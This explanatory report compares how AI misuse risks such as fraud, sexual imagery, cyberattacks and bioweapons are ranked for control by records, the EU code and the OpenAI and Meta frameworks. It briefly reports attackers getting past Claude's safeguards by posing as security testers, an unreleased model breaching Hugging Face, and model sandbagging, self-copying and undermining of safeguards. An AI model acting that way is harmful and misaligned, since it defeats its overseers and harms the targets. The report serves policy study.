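# How AI Misuse Risks Are Ranked for Control: Scale, Substitutability and Other Factors Beyond Observed Harm

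## Observed harm, expected harm and priority for control

AI misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to harm people or break the law. Examples include cloning a voice for a phone scam, making a fake nude picture of a classmate, breaking into a company's network and, so far mainly as a prospect, making a biological weapon. Governments and AI companies cannot guard against all of these equally, because testing, monitoring and enforcement cost money and restrictions also affect honest users. So they set priorities, and they have placed the strictest controls on biological and chemical weapons and cyberattacks, although fraud and sexual imagery account for far more of the recorded cases.

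Whether that order makes sense depends on what the ranking is based on. A *dangerous capability* is something an AI system can do, or help a person do, that could cause serious harm if misused. *Observed harm* is harm that has happened and been recorded. *Expected harm* is the size of each possible harm multiplied by its probability, added up over a stated period, so a 1% chance of 1,000 deaths in a year counts as 10 deaths a year. *Control priority* is how high a category of misuse ranks when governments and companies allocate rules, safeguards and enforcement effort.

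### What the records count

Figures on fraud come mostly from victims. The Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), where people report online crime to the FBI, began counting AI-related complaints as a group in 2025. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counted 22,364 of them among that year's 1,008,597 complaints. They accounted for $893 million of the $20.877 billion in total losses, or about 4%. Investment scams, in which criminals use AI to hold thousands of differently worded conversations at once and to fake endorsements by celebrities and executives, made up $632 million of the AI-related losses. Business email compromise, in which a criminal poses as a company's boss or another official to redirect a payment, was second at $30 million.

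This count includes only complaints that mention AI, and the FBI warns that many victims of investment scams do not realise how far AI may be involved. The total therefore almost certainly understates how often scammers use AI. It may still overstate how much harm AI added, because investment fraud was common before chatbots and some of these victims would have lost their money anyway. The data also cover only one year, so they cannot show a trend.

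The figures on sexual imagery of children are larger and much harder to interpret. US technology companies must report suspected abuse material to the CyberTipline of the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC). NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* records 1.5 million reports with a link to generative AI, up from 67,000 the year before. More than 1.1 million of them came from Amazon, which was scanning the data it uses to train its models. The Stanford researcher Riana Pfefferkorn explains in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* that companies tick the reporting form's single "Generative AI" box for quite different reasons. In the first half of 2025, Amazon ticked it about 380,000 times for apparent matches with known material, none of it AI-generated. At least 78% of the "generative AI" reports in those six months therefore involved no AI-generated abuse imagery.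 For half a year, newspapers and a Senate bill's press release had cited the number as proof of a surge in such imagery.

Excluding Amazon's submissions, there were more than 182,000 reports of people possessing, making or trying to make such material. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* breaks these down by how AI was involved. About 7,000 reports concern users who generated or possessed AI-made imagery, 30,000 concern users who uploaded a file and typed a prompt to try to generate it, and 145,000 concern users who applied an AI tool to an existing abuse file without a text prompt. A further 133,000 reports, outside the 182,000, had too little detail for NCMEC to tell what role AI played. Companies also undercount AI-generated files. NCMEC's staff classified more than 158,000 files from 2023 to 2025 as AI-generated, while the companies that submitted files flagged only about 11,000.

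The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British body that finds and removes abuse material, has analysts check each file against the legal definition, so its counts are smaller and more reliable. They confirmed 6,310 AI-generated images in the first half of 2026, 40% more than in all of 2025, according to the Free Press Journal's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026). Videos rose faster, from 13 in 2024 to 3,443 in 2025, according to the IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Videos*, but made up only about 5% of the criminal videos the analysts assessed in 2025. Of the AI videos, 65% were in the most severe category, compared with 43% of the others. These figures count files, and one child may appear in many of them, as the IWF cautions about its figures in *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*.

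Reports from children themselves are closer to a count of victims. In the first half of 2026, a British helpline received 420 reports in which a child believed that someone had faked sexual imagery of them, compared with 397 in all of 2025. The IWF's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* (2026) states that faking here includes ordinary photo editing.

The numbers for adults are even rougher. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, estimated that Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days around New Year 2026. The researchers examined a random sample of 20,000 images and scaled up to the 4.6 million that Grok made in the period, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. They counted pictures of people in underwear or swimwear as sexualised,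 according to The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days*. A summary in Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* notes that they did not try to establish whether the people shown had consented. Yet the OECD's incident monitor entry, *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), describes all 3 million as non-consensual, in a summary labelled "AI generated". Anyone who ranks harms by adding up database entries will pick up errors of this kind.

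AI-related cyber intrusion rarely appears in complaint data. Of the 3,611 ransomware complaints the FBI lists for 2025, 16 were AI-related, with no reported losses. This low count is weak evidence that such attacks are rare, since a firm that finds its files locked can seldom tell what tools the attacker used. AI companies can detect misuse more easily because they can watch how customers use their models. In mid-September 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, noticed suspicious activity. It made the campaign public two months later in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The law firm Paul, Weiss summarises the findings in *Anthropic disrupts first documented case of large scale AI orchestrated cyberattack*. The attackers got past Claude's safeguards by posing as a security firm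 engaged in defensive testing. They targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the operation on its own.

This is one company's account of events on its own systems, and the share of the work done does not measure the damage. Anthropic also cannot see what attackers do with a competitor's model or one they run on their own machines. Still, this is no longer the only reported case. Malpedia's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), an entry in an online malware library, links to an Anthropic misuse report of September 2026 tagged with 37 labels of the type that Anthropic gave to the espionage group. The tags do not show how many of those labels concern intrusion.

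None of the figures above includes a mass-casualty attack carried out with AI's help, but they could hardly include one, because the FBI's list of crime types has no category for biological or chemical attacks and the child-protection bodies don't track them. The available evidence on biological weapons comes from tests. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with guidance from over 100 experts, notes that several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop such weapons. Failing to rule out such help falls well short of demonstrating a danger, and comparing it with $893 million in reported losses means comparing two different kinds of evidence.

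### Harms, capabilities and controls

People arguing about priority often confuse three rankings. The first, a ranking of harms, compares outcomes such as deaths, money lost or children abused. Even this takes judgement, because no common unit measures both a defrauded pensioner's lost savings and the distress of a fourteen-year-old whose fake nude picture is circulating at school.

A ranking of AI capabilities may not match a ranking of harms. One capability can contribute to several harms. Fluent, personalised conversation helps people run investment and romance scams and groom children, and skill at finding software flaws could help both extortionists and spies. A harm may also depend on much besides AI. For example, someone who wants to release a pathogen needs materials and laboratory skill as well as instructions.

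Controls can also be ranked, by comparing what each rule or safeguard would change with the burdens it would impose. Fraud leads the FBI's AI figures, but a chatbot that refused to write persuasive messages would be of little use to honest businesses, and most scam messages look innocent one at a time. Other measures may do more. The FBI credits Operation Level Up, its effort against cryptocurrency investment scams, with cutting potential losses by more than $500 million since 2024. By contrast, it is hard to think of an honest user who would be harmed by the UK law against adapting an AI model to create abuse imagery or distributing a model adapted in that way.

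Someone can consistently believe that fraud does the most harm today and that AI models should have their tightest safeguards on biology, because ranking harms is different from ranking controls. Fraud could deserve a lot of police funding and still be a poor target for restrictions on AI models.

### Why the record can mislead

Suppose misuse in category A kills 500 people every year, and category B has a 0.5% chance each year of an attack that kills 200,000. The expected harm of category B is 0.005 × 200,000 = 1,000 deaths a year, twice that of category A.

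If each year's chance is independent of the others, the probability that category B has produced no attack after ten years is 0.995 to the tenth power, or about 95%. The record would then show 5,000 deaths under A and none under B, and a ranking by observed harm would put B last. In the other 5% of cases, the record overstates B's expected harm, because even a single attack averages out to 20,000 deaths a year over the decade, twenty times the expected toll. Waiting for more data would help little, since it takes 139 years for an attack to become more likely than not.

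An empty record also reveals very little about the probability itself. The two categories tie when the yearly chance of a category B attack is 0.25%, and ten quiet years are nearly as likely above that point as below it:

| Yearly chance of a category B attack | Expected deaths a year | Chance of ten years without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 100 | 99.5% |
| 0.25% | 500 | 97.5% |
| 0.5% | 1,000 | 95.1% |
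| 5% | 10,000 | 59.9% |

Ruling out a yearly attack probability of 0.25% or more with 95% confidence would require about 1,200 years without an attack. Estimating the risk is even harder in practice because AI systems change from year to year, so the absence of an attack in 2023 is poor evidence about the models of 2026.

Category B ranks above category A only if its probability is close to the 0.5% its supporters assume, and the record cannot establish that figure or show that the probability is zero. Estimates have to come from expert judgement, capability tests or models of how an attack would unfold. If the true figure is 0.2%, expected harm falls to 400 deaths a year and category A ranks first. Critics can also fairly object that a large enough hypothetical death toll will put a category first in any such comparison, however weak the evidence for its probability. The arithmetic shows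 only that a category with no recorded deaths can have high expected harm, and does not establish whether any actual category of AI misuse resembles B.

Policymakers have to decide whether to act before the data are conclusive, a problem Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma." Acting too early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting may leave society exposed to serious harm.

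### What the record is good for

The case for putting observed harm first starts with the people already harmed. NCMEC counts more than 275 children whom investigators identified in 2024 and 2025 as direct victims of AI-generated abuse imagery, many of them targeted by people they knew. Complainants aged 60 and over reported $352 million in AI-related losses to the FBI, close to 40% of the total. These victims' claim to protection doesn't depend on anyone's estimate of probability. A government that neglects them to guard against a speculative catastrophe accepts a definite loss for an uncertain gain and should be able to justify that choice.

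Records also show what attackers prefer. According to the FBI's figures, criminals with access to general-purpose AI have used it mostly for investment scams, and complaints involving cryptocurrency account for $659 million of the $893 million. These are familiar crimes that pay well and can be repeated cheaply. Forecasts of mass-casualty misuse have to assume an attacker with very different aims. The scarcity of such people is a reason for lower estimates, but a limited one, because category B requires only one such attacker. Most criminals' preferences help predict next year's fraud, but they are a poor guide to the intentions of the rare person or group who would attempt a massacre.

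Finally, the record of observed harm corrects speculation, sometimes by showing that harm is worse than expected. Anthropic had predicted that attackers' use of AI would keep developing, but the espionage campaign surprised it by how quickly this had happened at scale. The jump from 13 AI-generated abuse videos to 3,443 in a year justifies action without any forecast. The record can also show that harm was overestimated. Most of a supposed surge disappeared once the truth about Amazon's reports was known, but until journalists found out what the ticked boxes meant, the raw count had misinformed the people writing the laws.

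Besides observed harm, a ranking can be based on the scale and probability of attacks that have not happened yet, including any increase in that probability as AI systems improve.

Expected harm includes both of these but omits other factors that affect control priority. A harm that spreads quickly gives defenders less time to respond. Irreversible damage can give one category priority over another with equal expected harm. Substitutability matters because an attacker with other good means to the same end loses little when an AI system refuses to help, so the marginal risk, meaning the risk the system adds, is small. Legitimate use matters because a restriction may hinder researchers, businesses and defenders more than it hinders attackers. The control must also work, since a rule that attackers can easily evade offers little protection even against a grave danger.

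## Which AI misuse risks laws and company policies put first

The rules for the most advanced AI models already include scale, speed, irreversibility and substitutability as written tests. Some of these rules are based on the EU's AI Act, which imposes duties on companies that offer such models in Europe. A code of practice sets out one way to meet those duties. Companies also set their own rules in *frontier safety frameworks*. A framework is a published policy on which capabilities a company tests its most advanced models for and what safeguards those capabilities trigger, and the company is free to rewrite it.

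The EU and the industry broadly agree on putting chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks first. They disagree about manipulation, nuclear weapons and loss of control. Fraud and sexual imagery get little or no priority.

### The EU code of practice

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the code covers "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". The AI Act presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The independent experts who led the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have duties for such models. They urged the Commission to revisit the threshold because hundreds of models may pass it within a few years. Signing the code is voluntary, but companies covered by the Act must meet its duties whether or not they sign.

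Signatories must treat four risks as systemic:

- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) attacks or accidents. A model adds to this risk if it significantly lowers the barriers for malicious actors or increases the damage they could do.
- Loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
- Cyber offence, meaning large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
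- Harmful manipulation, meaning the strategic distortion of what large populations or high-stakes decision-makers believe or do, through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting.

Loss of control is on the same list as the misuse risks, and testing for it leaves less effort for testing the others, although it is not misuse because the harm can occur without anyone intending it.

Before putting a model on the market, a signatory has to analyse each systemic risk on the list and compare it with acceptance criteria it has already written down. If the risk is too high, the company must add safeguards and assess the model again.

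For other risks, each signatory to the code compiles its own list of candidates from five broad types: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Companies must draw on examples from the European Commission, which include economic security, child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images. The code therefore requires each company only to consider abuse imagery.

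Companies decide which candidate risks count as systemic by looking at what the code calls the nature of the risk. Three characteristics are essential. The risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", it must have a significant impact on the EU market, and that impact must be able to spread at scale through the businesses that build on the model. Six more characteristics are "contributing", meaning that they strengthen the case for treating a risk as systemic. The risk may grow with a model's capabilities, grow with its reach, materialise faster than anyone can respond, set off other risks, cause harm that is difficult or impossible to reverse, or let a small number of people cause disproportionate harm.

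The requirement about high-impact capabilities is the main reason fraud and sexual imagery rank low. The experts who led the drafting read the Act as covering only risks specific to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Tools that make fake nude pictures and chatbots that write convincing scam messages can be far less capable than that. A rule for the 5 to 15 companies at the frontier is therefore the wrong way to control most of these tools, however many victims they have. The code leaves such harms largely to other EU laws, which it acknowledges as complements. Because its order of priority partly reflects a decision about whom to regulate, it is not a ranking of harms.

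The code also allows companies to act before there is a record of harm. Signatories accept the precautionary principle for risks that science cannot yet fully assess, and they agree to consider where adoption and research are heading. Where the appendix on systemic risks is unclear, they are to interpret it in light of the probability and severity of harm.

The European Commission does not, however, show how any of the four specified risks scores on the nine characteristics, or estimate how probable any of them is. It cites only the types, nature and sources of risk in general, along with "international approaches". The case for a pandemic agent is easy to reconstruct, because it could spread quickly, could not be recalled and might need only a few people to release it. Harmful manipulation fits the characteristics less well, because a campaign to change what a population believes may take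 months and other people can argue back. It can still qualify, since the code doesn't require a risk to have all six contributing characteristics.

### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is stricter in this respect. The company, which makes ChatGPT, uses an *all-conditions rule*, meaning that a category gets priority only if it meets every criterion on a list. A capability becomes a "Tracked Category", with regular testing and safeguards prepared in advance, if the risk it creates is:

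- Plausible: there is an identifiable causal pathway by which frontier AI could enable severe harm.
- Measurable: the company can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
- Severe: the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars.
- Net new: without frontier AI, nobody can currently bring about the outcome at that scale, at that cost or with that kind of attacker. The framework suggests the tools of 2021 as the baseline.
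- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm immediately, or it is inevitable because no feasible measure can remedy it.

Three categories meet the company's criteria: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, which is the ability of an AI system to speed up AI research. Each has two thresholds. "High" means that a model significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and the company must have adequate safeguards before it releases the model. "Critical" means that a model poses an unprecedented kind of threat, and the company must also have safeguards in place during development.

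In biology and chemistry, a model reaches High if it gives someone with only basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat. It reaches Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can engineer or synthesize a biological threat from start to finish without human intervention. In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or automate finding and exploiting software flaws useful to attackers. It reaches Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and execute new kinds of attack from a single high-level goal.

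OpenAI says biological risks matter because a novel agent as lethal and transmissible as the worst known ones could cause millions of deaths, and society has few safeguards against it. Within its combined biological and chemical category, the company ranks biology higher because the potential severity is greater, and it uses biological tests as the indicator for both.

It gives no such estimate for cyberattacks. At the High level, it warns that automation may upset the balance between attack and defence by increasing the volume of existing attacks, but it does not show that this would cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. It also has a reason that applies only to cyber, which is that a model able to act autonomously for long periods and break through the company's own monitoring might leave the company unable to track any of the other risks.

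#### What the criteria leave out

Persuasion was one of OpenAI's tracked categories until April 2025, and recent models had already reached "medium" risk on it, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). OpenAI removed it because persuasion risks did not fit its definition of severe harm and because it thought many of them need society-wide solutions. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the company now handles these risks through other policies, including restrictions on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying. The decision drew objections, and *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* called for bringing the category back.

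At the same time, OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons down to a list of "Research Categories", which it studies but does not yet track. It points out that the expertise needed to build a working nuclear weapon is classified, that fissile material and specialised equipment are hard to get, and that nobody can fully study the problem outside a classified setting. OpenAI does not name the criterion that nuclear weapons fail, but these reasons concern measurability and, to a lesser extent, plausibility, and have little to do with the size of the harm. A category can therefore drop in the ranking because a private company cannot test for it. OpenAI still builds its models to refuse high-risk questions about making weapons and tests whether they do.

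The other Research Categories concern a model's own behaviour, such as deliberately underperforming in tests, copying itself or undermining its safeguards.

The "net new" criterion bears most directly on observed harm. It excludes anything criminals can already do at the same scale and cost without frontier AI, however much damage it causes. This probably excludes much of the fraud in the FBI's figures. OpenAI treats experience with past models as an important source of information about existing risks, but adds that new ones may require significant safeguards against "harms that have never been realized".

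Even so, an old crime counts as net new if AI makes it possible at a much larger scale or a much lower cost. The automation of "existing cyberattacks" qualifies on this basis, and fraud could too.

#### The rewrite announced in August 2026

OpenAI told reporters on 18 August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. The announcement came after an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Axios describes most of the framework as dating back to 2023, but OpenAI's change log lists the five criteria among the revisions of April 2025.

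Two weeks after the announcement, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reported that Astra was the company's first model to meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI made this assessment under the existing framework, before its replacement was ready. In April 2025, the company had expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level, and had promised to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified suitable safeguards.

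OpenAI's criteria of April 2025 still appear to be in force. The posts from 7 October to 9 November on its news page, *Safety*, include an update to the document that describes how its models should behave, but no new Preparedness Framework. A later post, *Managing frontier AI risk* of 18 November, deals with containing, testing and monitoring models.

### Meta's framework and the industry's common ground

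OpenAI acknowledges that its criteria draw partly on Meta's. In its Frontier AI Framework of February 2025, Meta (2025) required a risk to be plausible, catastrophic, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable, and defined these terms almost as OpenAI does. OpenAI made measurability a separate criterion, but Meta had partly covered it under "plausible" by asking for a threat scenario that its staff could simulate. Meta called cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons the "most urgent catastrophic outcomes" and said it preferred to concentrate on them rather than spread its efforts across many theoretical risks.

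In April 2026 Meta replaced that document with its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which kept the four criteria and added loss of control as a third area. The new framework also lowered the bar for action. A model previously had to "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario to reach the top threshold, but it now gets a high or critical rating if it could "substantially contribute" to one.

Meta also changed its response to a high rating from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations", and its response to a critical rating from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations". This probably changed less in practice than on paper, because the 2025 text already allowed Meta to reduce a model's risk with safeguards and then proceed. Still, Meta made these changes on its own authority. The EU code limits this freedom a little by requiring signatories to notify the EU's AI Office of their frameworks and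 record how and why they change them.

Meta's framework includes fraud as one of three catastrophic outcomes under cybersecurity, defined as large-scale casualties or significant financial loss from "scaled long form fraud, extortion, and scams". In its scenario, AI selects the victims, builds their trust over time, coordinates activity across several platforms and moves the money, at far lower cost than is feasible without frontier AI. One model might run tens of thousands of realistic accounts at once, or launder the proceeds while adapting to banks' controls. This is a larger version of the investment scams that already cause the largest AI-related losses in the FBI's figures. A framework for catastrophes can therefore include a harm that already occurs, provided that AI changes its scale or cost.

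Fraud is nonetheless harder for Meta to test for. Meta rates a model's intrusion risk as moderate or lower, and requires no harder tests, if the model's success rate within ten attempts stays below 75% in every category of simple hacking exercise. It has no comparable threshold for fraud. Staff and outside experts instead study how scammers work, look for bottlenecks that AI might remove, and design a test for each one. Meta also does not explain how fraud meets the company's last criterion, given that a scammer may spend weeks winning a victim's trust and that banks or police can sometimes recover the money.

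Meta leaves nuclear and radiological weapons in a list of "emerging" risks. It argues that the main obstacle to a nuclear weapon is getting the materials, which expert information from an AI model would not remove. This is an argument about marginal risk, whereas OpenAI put more weight on how hard the question is to study. Meta's list also includes attacks with drone swarms and other machines, for which it considers the available tests too immature.

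A broader survey comes from the industry body whose members in mid-2025 were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) found that every member's framework covered at least two of three areas: CBRN weapons, advanced cyber threats and advanced autonomous behaviour. It identified four features that make a risk suitable for such a framework:

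- The model creates heightened marginal risk, and is more than an equally effective alternative to tools such as search engines.
- The harm could be severe and large in scale.
- There is a credible pathway to it, even if it is unlikely.
- Its effects could be instantaneous or irreversible, which leaves developers little time to react.

The Frontier Model Forum adds that governments in different countries generally acknowledge these risks, and that international laws sometimes cover them, while cultural differences may shape how people see other AI risks. This is a fair point about chemical and biological weapons, but a weak reason for leaving out other misuse, because few people anywhere would defend child sexual abuse material. Such material is left out because of the other features, especially the focus on catastrophic scale and on what the most advanced models add.

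Under the companies' definitions, a risk counts as credible or plausible if it has an identifiable pathway to harm, whether its yearly chance is 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000. Expected harm, which depends on that probability, plays no explicit part in the choice of categories. The Frontier Model Forum explains that estimates of extreme AI risks are mostly qualitative, and that any numbers often come from experts rather than historical data. It warns developers against becoming "overly speculative" but gives no rule for when a risk is too unlikely to consider.

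### Where the lists agree and differ

The table compares the four lists. "Listed" means that the category is on the main list of priorities.

| Category | European Commission | OpenAI, April 2025 | Meta, April 2026 | Frontier Model Forum, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Listed | Listed | Listed | Common area |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Listed | Research only | Emerging risk | Common area |
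| Cyberattack | Listed | Listed | Listed | Common area |
| Manipulation or persuasion | Listed | Left to other policies | Not listed | Not a common area |
| Fraud and scams | Not named | Not listed | Listed under cybersecurity | Not a common area |
| Sexual imagery | Example for companies to consider | Not listed | Not listed | Not a common area |
| Loss of control | Listed | Self-improvement listed; other forms research only | Listed | Common area |

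Chemical and biological weapons and cyberattack appear in every column. That agreement is weaker evidence than four independent judgements would be, because OpenAI borrowed from Meta, the Forum was describing its own members' policies, and the European Commission took international approaches into account. An error in the shared reasoning could have spread to all of them.

The EU and OpenAI would differ on manipulation however persuasive AI models were, because they count different harms and combine their criteria differently. The European Commission includes damage to democratic processes and fundamental rights, which is hard to express in deaths or dollars. OpenAI measures severity only in deaths, injuries and economic damage, so a campaign that swung an election without physically hurting anyone might not count as severe.

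The split over nuclear weapons comes partly from how risks are grouped. The EU code treats chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats as one category, so including nuclear risk needs no separate justification. OpenAI and Meta assessed nuclear risk on its own and found reasons to set it aside. A company that follows the EU code still has to assess it.

Loss of control has moved up the lists, although it doesn't fit their criteria well. Meta requires a causal pathway to a catastrophic outcome, but for loss of control it accepts the failure of a control mechanism as the outcome, such as losing the ability to evaluate a model before release or monitor it in use. Meta says many of the eventual harms may be impossible to foresee, and it assumes that catastrophic harm would follow sooner or later. This may well be prudent, but it is a looser standard than Meta applies to nuclear weapons,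 whose effects are well known.

OpenAI and Meta explain several of their individual decisions, so outsiders can check whether the reasons hold. The European Commission lists more characteristics but gives little argument about particular risks, although only its list is backed by legal duties under the AI Act.

### How large a harm has to be

Laws and company policies differ more in how large a harm must be to qualify than in which categories they cover. The table includes the UK's National Risk Register, a government planning document rather than an AI rule, which the Frontier Model Forum cites for comparison.

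| Source | Deaths or injuries | Economic damage |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, "severe harm" | Death or grave injury of thousands of people | Hundreds of billions of dollars |
| Frontier Model Forum, "catastrophic potential" | Severe harm to many people, no number | Tens of billions of dollars |
| Meta, cybersecurity outcomes | Large-scale casualties, no number | Significant financial loss, no number |
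| European Commission, appendix on systemic risks | No number | No number |
| UK National Risk Register, "catastrophic" | More than 1,000 deaths | Tens of billions of pounds |

OpenAI's economic floor is about ten times the Forum's, and this difference could determine whether fraud qualifies. The FBI reported $893 million in AI-related losses for 2025. Taking "tens of billions" to mean at least $20 billion, those losses would have to grow about 22-fold to reach the Forum's floor, and about 224-fold to reach OpenAI's at $200 billion. Even the FBI's total for all internet crime that year, nearly $21 billion, would only just pass the Forum's floor. Reported losses in one country understate the worldwide total, so fraud is closer to both floors than these figures imply, but it is unlikely to be close to OpenAI's.

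None of the definitions specifies how to add up many small harms. OpenAI's threshold is thousands of victims or hundreds of billions of dollars in losses, but OpenAI gives no period for counting them and does not require them to come from a single event. A decade of scams against millions of people might therefore be severe enough to qualify, just as a single attack on a power grid might. A rule that required one large incident would exclude most fraud. Meta goes further towards counting small losses together, since its fraud outcome covers losses to individuals as well as organisations.

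Little of the harm from sexual imagery is death or economic damage, so whether it meets OpenAI's severity criterion depends mostly on whether severe psychological harm counts as a "grave injury", a term the company leaves undefined. If it does, a few thousand seriously affected children would be enough. Otherwise, however many children were affected, only physical injuries or deaths that followed from the abuse would count. People who want governments and companies to put recorded harm first can reasonably object that this definition determines the ranking before anyone has compared the harms.

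OpenAI says its high bar gives the most severe risks attention "commensurate with their magnitude", and that its other safety measures address many harms below it. This division is sensible if those measures work, but they do not carry the same commitments. The framework requires the company to hold back a model with a dangerous result in biology or cybersecurity until it has adequate safeguards, but sets no such threshold for fraud or sexual imagery.

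## How chemical weapons control ranks chemicals

Diplomats had to rank toxic chemicals for control long before AI companies wrote their frameworks. Many chemicals can kill, industry depends on some of the most dangerous ones, and inspectors can visit only so many factories. The Chemical Weapons Convention, a treaty that opened for signature in 1993, took effect in 1997 and has 193 members, uses a general ban to define which acts are illegal and three lists of chemicals, called schedules, to set how closely inspectors watch. The number of people a chemical has killed affects its place on the schedules, but other factors can outweigh it.

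### A ban based on purpose

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) implements the treaty. Article II defines a chemical as toxic if its action on life processes can kill people or animals, harm them permanently or incapacitate them temporarily. Any toxic chemical is a chemical weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose and the type and quantity fit that purpose. Diplomats call this rule the *general-purpose criterion*.

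The treaty's permitted purposes include industry, farming, research, medicine, protection against poisons, military uses that don't rely on a chemical's toxicity, and law enforcement. Police may therefore use tear gas against rioters, but an army that uses it as a method of warfare breaks the treaty.

If the treaty tested only intent, a government could easily cheat by claiming that any stockpile was for research. The requirement about types and quantities guards against this, according to *Fundamental Provisions*, a guide from NACWC, India's national authority for the treaty. A laboratory that tests gas masks could plausibly need a few grams of nerve agent, but not several hundred tonnes.

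Because the ban covers every toxic chemical, it doesn't need updating when someone invents a new one. A chemical intended as a weapon counts as one whether or not it appears in the schedules, according to OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?*

Inspectors can measure what is in a storage tank but not what the owner plans to do with it, and they could not visit every site that holds something poisonous. The schedules make verification manageable. According to the OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals*, which contains the schedules, they identify chemicals for verification and do not define chemical weapons. Moving a chemical from one schedule to another changes what governments must report and what inspectors check, but using it as a weapon remains illegal.

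In OPCW's *Scheduled chemicals and riot control agents* (2024), a guide for diplomats, Schedule 1 has 16 entries, Schedule 2 has 14 and Schedule 3 has 17. The schedules cover more chemicals than they have entries, because a single entry in Schedule 1 or 2 can be a whole family of related molecules.

### The guidelines for each schedule

The table summarizes the annex's guidelines for deciding where a chemical belongs. A precursor is an ingredient that reacts to form a toxic chemical.

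| Criterion | Schedule 1 | Schedule 2 | Schedule 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| History as a weapon | Developed, produced, stockpiled or used | Not a criterion | Produced, stockpiled or used |
| Risk to the treaty's purpose | "High risk" | "Significant risk" | "Risk" |
| Toxicity and other properties | "Would" enable use as a weapon | "Could" enable it | "Might" enable it |
| Similarity to other chemicals | Closely related to a toxic chemical in Schedule 1, with comparable properties known or expected | Not a criterion | Not a criterion |
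| Role as a precursor | Used in the final stage of making a Schedule 1 chemical | Used in a final-stage reaction, or otherwise important, in making the most dangerous listed chemicals | Important in making chemicals in Schedule 1 or precursors in Schedule 2 |
| Peaceful use | Little or none | Not made in large commercial quantities | May be made in large commercial quantities |

A chemical's history as a weapon is only one criterion among several, and it can't separate Schedule 1, the top schedule, from Schedule 3, the bottom one, because it appears in both in nearly the same words. The one difference is that Schedule 1 also counts chemicals "developed" as weapons, so a poison from an abandoned military programme can qualify even if it never harmed anyone. Schedule 2 has no such criterion.

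The similarity criterion relies more on prediction. If a chemical is structurally close to a known nerve agent and chemists expect it to behave like one, that is a reason to put it in Schedule 1 before anybody has made a weapon from it. In AI misuse terms, this is a judgement about a dangerous capability.

Peaceful use ranks the chemicals most clearly, from those with almost no civilian purpose in Schedule 1 to those that industry may make in bulk in Schedule 3. The toxicity criterion is vaguer. Its three versions differ by one verb, and none includes a lethal dose. The guidelines also give no tonnage for "large commercial quantities" and no estimate of how probable an attack is.

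Officials must take these criteria "into account", but the guidelines do not specify how many a chemical must meet or how much weight each one carries. OpenAI's framework is stricter because a category must meet all five of its criteria. The looser chemical guidelines let negotiators list a chemical that is very dangerous by one criterion and unremarkable by another. They also make decisions harder to check, because two people could apply them correctly to the same chemical and reach different answers.

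A large civilian market counts in favour of lighter controls on a chemical because controlling it would cost more, not because the chemical is less deadly. NACWC explains that the treaty requires governments to carry out verification without hampering economic or technological development. The schedules therefore rank chemicals by how strictly they are controlled, and some of the placements would look very odd in a ranking of dangers.

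### What a place on each schedule triggers

The detailed rules are in a second annex, the *Annex on Implementation and Verification*. The rules for Schedule 1 are in the copy on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, those for Schedule 2 are in the copy hosted by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), and the threshold for declaring Schedule 3 plants is in a South African copy on acts.co.za.

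| Rule | Schedule 1 | Schedule 2 | Schedule 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on quantity | 1 tonne per country, for all Schedule 1 chemicals together | None | None |
| Purposes | Research, medicine, pharmaceuticals and protection only | Any purpose the treaty permits | Any purpose the treaty permits |
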